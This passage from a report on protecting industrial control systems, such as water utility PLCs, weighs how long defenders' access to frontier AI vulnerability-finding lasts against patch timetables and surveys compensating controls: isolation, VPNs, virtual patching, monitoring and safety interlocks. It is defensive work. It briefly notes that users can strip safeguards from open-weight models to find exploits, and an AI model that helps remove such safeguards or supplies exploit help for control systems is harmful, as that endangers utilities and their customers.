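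Attackers are most likely to catch up by using open-weight models. Anyone can download one and run it privately, so its maker can't watch for misuse or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. The lag may be different in cybersecurity, because a model can nearly match the leading ones at ordinary programming but be much worse at writing exploits. Anthropic's forecast also covers closed models, so it gives only a rough idea of when an equally capable open-weight model will appear.

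The lead may also have been shorter than the forecast suggests. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This suggests that officials already saw a second company's model as a comparable risk less than three months after Glasswing began. In October, Sabin wrote that hackers were gaining access to capabilities similar to those of the leading AI models. Effective safeguards could still extend the lead if every company with a strong model used them.

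The next table compares Anthropic's forecast with the pumping station's invented timetable, in which a fix arrives six months after discovery. It assumes that a defender finds the flaw on the first day of access. A negative number means that attackers catch up before the station has the fix.

| Defender's access begins | Lead over attackers | Time left after installation |
|---|---|---|
| April, first Glasswing partners | 8 to 14 months | 2 to 8 months |
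| June, power and water organisations | 6 to 12 months | 0 to 6 months |
| October, OT programme | 2 to 8 months | −4 to 2 months |

Even the April partners had little time to spare for flaws found later. If a company searched its code for five months before finding a flaw, the station would install the fix in March, 11 months after access began. That would be three months too late if attackers caught up in December, and three months early if they caught up the following June. OT suppliers therefore lost time that mattered by waiting from April to June, because those two months are a third of the station's six-month timetable.

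Six months is probably optimistic for many plants, since the older measurements above suggest that most exposed devices stayed unpatched for at least seven months. A plant that shuts down for maintenance once a year could miss the whole lead if the patch arrived just after the shutdown.

The lead is still useful because a controller maker can remove flaws from products before selling them, which avoids the need to patch those flaws at the plant. Vendors can also use it to repair firewalls and remote-access products, which operators can update sooner. But the lead doesn't protect against attackers who use old flaws, which are public and can be exploited without the best model. Forescout's test used a commercially available model and a five-year-old flaw. A 14-month head start would not have protected the exposed Rockwell controllers that still had a serious flaw more than seven years after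 its disclosure.

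## What protects a plant that cannot be patched

Some plants run equipment that will never be patched. About two in five known flaws in US water equipment have no fix (Udinmwen, 2026, *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*). These plants depend on compensating controls, as does any plant that has to wait for its next shutdown to install a patch.

In August 2026, the NSA and other US agencies issued advisory AA26-231A to warn of AI-assisted attacks on Siemens controllers. Patching is only one of the seven steps they gave operators.

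| Step in the advisory | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List every controller, its software version and the routes to it | Devices nobody knew were online | Everything, until someone acts on the list |
| Install security patches | Known flaws | Weak passwords, insecure design |
| Take controllers off the internet and separate them from the office network | Strangers, whatever weakness they hoped to use | Intruders who arrive over a permitted connection |
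| Require passwords and a second login check, and accept commands only from approved computers | Default or stolen passwords, some misuse of insecure design | Flaws that bypass the login, an approved computer under an intruder's control |
| Log and monitor traffic | Intrusions that would otherwise go unnoticed | The first harmful command |
| Switch off features the plant doesn't use | Flaws in those features | Flaws in the features it needs |
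| Ask Siemens for advice on the particular model | Unsuitable settings, incompatible patches | Weaknesses with no known remedy |

The agencies also refer operators to *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, a fact sheet from CISA, the FBI, EPA and DOE that adds a recommendation to practice running the plant by hand.

### Closing the routes to a controller

An attacker who can't send messages to a controller can't exploit its flaws, guess its password or take advantage of a missing password. Forescout, which sells security products for such equipment, considers isolation the main practical protection because industrial protocols have weak authentication or none.

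Utilities often still need remote access to pumping stations. For this, CISA, the FBI, the EPA and DOE recommend a private network connection and a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that staff must log in to. They also advise limiting each user's access to what the job requires and closing unused accounts.

CISA (2026) warned in July that attackers were reaching controllers through mobile modems, some of which contractors or vendors may have installed without anyone recording them. In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, Adrian Cheek (2026) of the security company Flare estimates that about a third of the internet addresses that seem to belong to Rockwell controllers actually belong to modems with a controller behind them. A utility that changes only the controller's settings may leave the modem open to attackers.

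Separating the office and control networks limits how far an intruder can get. A firewall between them allows only listed connections, and data that both sides need passes through a buffer network, so no office computer contacts a controller directly. If data only has to flow outwards, as production figures do, the plant can use a one-way gateway, whose hardware can't send anything back.

Dragos' incident work supports network separation but doesn't quantify the benefit. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* describes attackers moving quickly from entry to disruption on flat networks, which have no internal barriers. Where plants had separated their networks well, similar intrusions were slower and easier to notice and handle. Dragos found poor separation in 81% of its assessments, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm the weakness causes. Dragos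 sells monitoring and SANS sells training, so both gain if plants worry about their networks.

A permitted connection can still carry an attack. In Poland, attackers crossed from a wind farm to a heat plant over a private network that the grid operator used. Of all the incidents Dragos has handled, 73% involved compromised logins for a VPN or a jump host, a computer users must log in to before reaching the control network. In a SANS survey of more than 330 professionals, half of the incidents began with unauthorised access from outside, often through a contractor's maintenance link. Fewer than 15% of the organisations had advanced controls on remote access, according to Channel Post MEA's *21.5% of Organizations Experienced an ICS/OT Cyber Incident in Past Year*. A VPN with one shared password is therefore only slightly better than an exposed controller.

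### Whether fewer controllers are exposed

After years of official warnings, internet exposure has fallen for some products but not overall. Forescout counted 47% fewer Rockwell controllers on the internet in June 2026 than in March 2020, although the number had risen slightly by August. For all types of control system combined, Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* reports a small rise since 2024. Pedro Umbelino of Bitsight, which sells security ratings, found that the company's count peaked in January 2025 and then levelled off (Umbelino, in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*; earlier Bitsight figures are in Cybersecurity Dive).

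| Source | What it counted | Number over time |
|---|---|---|
| Forescout | Rockwell controllers worldwide | 7,814 (March 2020), 4,169 (June 2026), 4,407 (August 2026) |
| Censys | Control-system hosts worldwide | About 129,000 (2024), 134,000 (early 2026) |
| Cybersecurity Dive and Umbelino, for Bitsight | Devices using common industrial protocols worldwide | 160,000 (early 2024), over 180,000 (end of 2024), about 170,000 (most of 2025) |

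All three companies sell security products or services, and their totals aren't comparable. A single company's figures can also be misleading. Censys found 3,891 Rockwell hosts in the United States in April 2026 and 2,945 in July, but Cheek warns that this 24% fall may not reflect any clean-up. Many of the devices go on and off the internet as their mobile links connect and drop. Flare found 1,512 Rockwell controllers in the country at one moment and 2,810 over a month. Scans also pick up decoys and may count a site several times if it has several devices. A utility that checks its own equipment once and finds nothing exposed may have checked while the link was down.

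The best evidence that exposure can fall quickly comes from a campaign that began in October 2024. Researchers at Censys, which sells internet scanning, found nearly 400 operator screens for US water facilities online. Anyone with a web browser could control 40 of them and view another 264. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* reports that the company gave the list to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose regional offices helped secure the screens, and that the manufacturer also helped its customers.

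Utilities had secured 24% of the open screens within nine days and 58% by mid-November. In May 2025, Censys found fewer than 20 still open. It searched for the product's security certificate rather than rechecking old internet addresses, so it didn't count a screen that had changed address as offline. The campaign had no comparison group, but such a fast drop right after the EPA's calls is unlikely to be a coincidence. Utilities also secured the screens much faster than the patching that Wang and colleagues measured.

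Other campaigns may be harder to run, because the open screens all came from one manufacturer and their web pages usually named the owner. About 70% of the control-system hosts that Censys detects are on consumer or mobile networks, where public records often name the phone company instead of the utility, so a researcher can find a controller without being able to warn its owner. In August 2026, CISA published guidance to help organisations search for their own exposed equipment (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*).

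### Filtering and watching the traffic

If a plant can't close the route to a vulnerable device, it may be able to filter the traffic that reaches the device. In virtual patching, a firewall in front of the device compares each message with known attack patterns and drops any that match. The device's software stays the same, so engineers don't have to wait for a vendor patch or, usually, for a shutdown.

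Virtual patching works best against coding mistakes, because an exploit often looks different from normal traffic. A device that is insecure by design is harder to protect this way, since an attacker's command to stop a pump may be identical to an operator's. The firewall then needs rules about which computers may send commands. It also misses attacks that bypass it, such as those through a forgotten modem, and it can't recognise an exploit that no pattern or more general rule covers. If it blocks a genuine command, it may stop the process it was meant to protect.

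Palo Alto Networks' *Protecting OT Environments from Frontier AI-Powered Attacks Starts with Operational Risk Prioritization* (2026) promotes the company's own filter and cites an independent test in which it blocked 69% more disguised "command-and-control" traffic than competing products. Attackers use such traffic to communicate with malicious software they have already installed, so the test doesn't measure how often the filter stops an exploit aimed at a PLC. The 69% figure is also hard to interpret without the competitors' score. The filter would have blocked about 85% of the traffic if competitors blocked half, but only about 17% if they blocked a tenth.

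The company says its product already uses AI to match a plant's flaws with available protections and to create the filtering rules. This could save engineers a lot of work, but the company gives no figures for how many flaws the rules cover or how often they block legitimate commands. It is still developing what it calls the next generation of "proactive" virtual patching, and warns that unreleased features may be delayed or never released.

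Monitoring can reveal an attack whatever weakness it exploits, including a stolen password. Software records the normal traffic on the control network and alerts staff to anything unusual, such as a change to a PLC's program outside planned maintenance. Someone then has to judge the alert and act on it. Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks have meaningful monitoring, though Dragos sells monitoring and has a commercial interest in a low estimate.

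Plants without monitoring may not realise they are under attack. In 30% of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025, the first sign was unexplained equipment behaviour, according to its *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*. Dragos also found that 82% of owners had no clear rule for when to treat this as a possible attack. Most incidents led to an outage of at least a week. Dragos blames missing data for some of the delay, but plants that call in outside investigators probably have worse incidents than most.

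### Limiting the damage

An independent safety system acts when the other protections have failed. It has its own sensors and controller, and shuts the process down when a measurement leaves its safe range. The pumping station could have a float switch that cuts power to the pump if the tank is about to overflow. The switch has no network connection, so an intruder who reprogrammed the PLC couldn't disable it remotely.

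A safety device's independence matters because attackers interfere with safety functions. The Iranian-affiliated group overrode instructions inside ordinary controllers, and a separate safety device would not have depended on those instructions. But a safety controller on a shared network is a target too. Triton attacked such controllers in 2017, and the NSA lists safety versions of Siemens PLCs among the models attackers were targeting in 2026.

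Many controllers have a physical key that blocks changes to their programs. The FBI and EPA recommend leaving it in the "run" position except during updates. They tell operators to check the program first, because turning the key also locks in any changes an intruder has already made.

A safety system protects people and equipment, but it may do so by stopping the service. To keep water flowing, a utility needs staff who can run the pumps by hand. The FBI and EPA found that the harm from the July 2026 attacks depended partly on whether victims could do this. In Plymouth, Minnesota, officials disconnected the controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer pumping stations and switched to manual operation. Braham's tower usually holds enough water for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, so its workers had time to restart the plant.

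CISA reported that other utilities had to operate manually for long periods or tell residents to boil their water. Manual operation needs enough people for every site and shift, and it can't replace a controller that has to react within milliseconds. A power grid also has much less stored supply than a water tower.

### Which flaw to treat first

Operators can't install every patch or build a filter for every flaw, so they have to choose which flaws to address. They can start by asking whether attackers are known to use a flaw, whether anyone could reach the device, and what a successful attack would do to the physical process. The usual severity score, which runs from 0 to 10, reflects how easily someone could exploit the flaw and what that would do to the computer, but not what the computer controls.

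Suppose the water utility learns of two flaws on the same day. One would let an attacker take over a server that stores old readings. The other would only let an attacker stop the pumping station's PLC. The PLC flaw scores lower because the attacker can't use it to steal or change data, but a stopped pump is what the utility fears. The chances and costs in the table are invented.

| | Records server | Pump's PLC |
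|---|---|---|
| Severity score | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Route from outside | None known | A contractor's modem |
| Known use by attackers | No | Yes |
| Chance of a successful attack before the next shutdown | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Cost of an attack | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss | $20 | $4,000 |

The utility should deal with the PLC first, even though its flaw has the lower score. It doesn't need to wait for the shutdown, because moving the modem to a private connection might cut the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 and the expected loss to $200. Engineers can then install the patch during planned maintenance.

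The order could change if the utility has overlooked a connection. Palo Alto Networks gives the example of a jump host that looks unimportant but can control hundreds of PLCs. If the records server could log in to the controllers at 50 similar stations, an attack on it might cost $10 million, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of that attack would mean an expected loss of $10,000. An AI tool can sort flaws in seconds by whether they are known to have been exploited, but it would rank the records server's flaw wrongly if its data left out the connection.

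### What small utilities can manage

The seven steps only help if someone has time to carry them out. CISA wrote in 2022 that small and medium-sized utilities were asking how to make progress with limited budgets, staff and expertise. A town with two water operators can unplug an unused modem, change a default password, turn a key and practise running the pumps by hand. It probably has no one to read alerts at night, so an expensive monitoring system might add little unless an outside company watches it.

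Contractors could do some of this work. The NSA asks utilities to pass the advisory to the companies that install and maintain their controllers and to request the changes. A contractor who used the same unsafe setup at 20 utilities could correct all 20 with one new design, although each site would still need a visit or a careful remote change. After the July attacks, support grew for stricter oversight and more money for utilities, according to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026). Stricter rules without the money would add obligations for the smallest utilities, which would still have only two operators to meet them.

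### Redesigning and replacing equipment

Compensating controls leave the weakness in place. For a device that is insecure by design, the lasting remedy is an authenticated protocol. The sender calculates a code from each message's contents and a secret key and attaches it to the message, and the controller rejects any message whose code is wrong. This would stop a stranger from giving commands even if the controller was on the internet. It wouldn't stop an intruder who had taken over an engineer's computer and could use its key, or one who exploited a coding mistake in the authentication.

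Secure versions exist for almost every major industrial protocol, but Umbelino finds that few plants use them. Rockwell's controllers use EtherNet/IP, whose secure version needs hardware that isn't yet standard. Older equipment rarely supports the secure version of IEC 104, a protocol common in power grids, because that version requires too much computing power. Plants also have to issue and renew the digital certificates that identify each device. If one expires unnoticed, a controller may start rejecting genuine commands. Many servers that use OPC UA, a newer protocol with strong encryption, still run with its security switched off, so better equipment doesn't help unless someone configures it.

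Manufacturers can prevent most memory errors, like the one in libIEC61850, by rewriting software in a memory-safe language such as Rust. This works even for errors that no AI tool has found, but it wouldn't add a missing password check or correct a mistake in the program's logic.

A rewrite is slow because the new software has to behave like the old, including its timing and its responses to other makers' equipment. Suppose, for illustration, that a library takes 1,000 working days to rewrite and 300 of those days go on writing code. If AI makes that part ten times faster, the rewrite still takes 730 days. AI would save much more time if it could also do most of the testing and review. Controllers already in plants would benefit only if they had room for the new software and their owners installed it.

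Most redesigned products will therefore reach plants as new equipment. Umbelino puts the working life of industrial hardware at 20 to 30 years. A utility that replaces its controllers evenly over 25 years will still have 80% of the old ones after five years. If it has 50 controllers and each costs a hypothetical $20,000 to buy, program and test, replacing them all costs $40,000 a year over 25 years or $200,000 a year over five. Private connections and firewalls at $2,000 a site would cost $100,000 in total and could be in place within months. A utility in this position should isolate everything first, then replace the controllers whose failure would do the most harm.

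The FBI and EPA advise utilities to keep a list of equipment that will lose its maker's support within the next 12 months, and to replace or isolate each item by a fixed date. New equipment also has risks. Umbelino points out that modern controllers often include web servers and connections to cloud services, each of which may contain flaws. New equipment may also outlast its maker's security updates, even under the EU's new rules.
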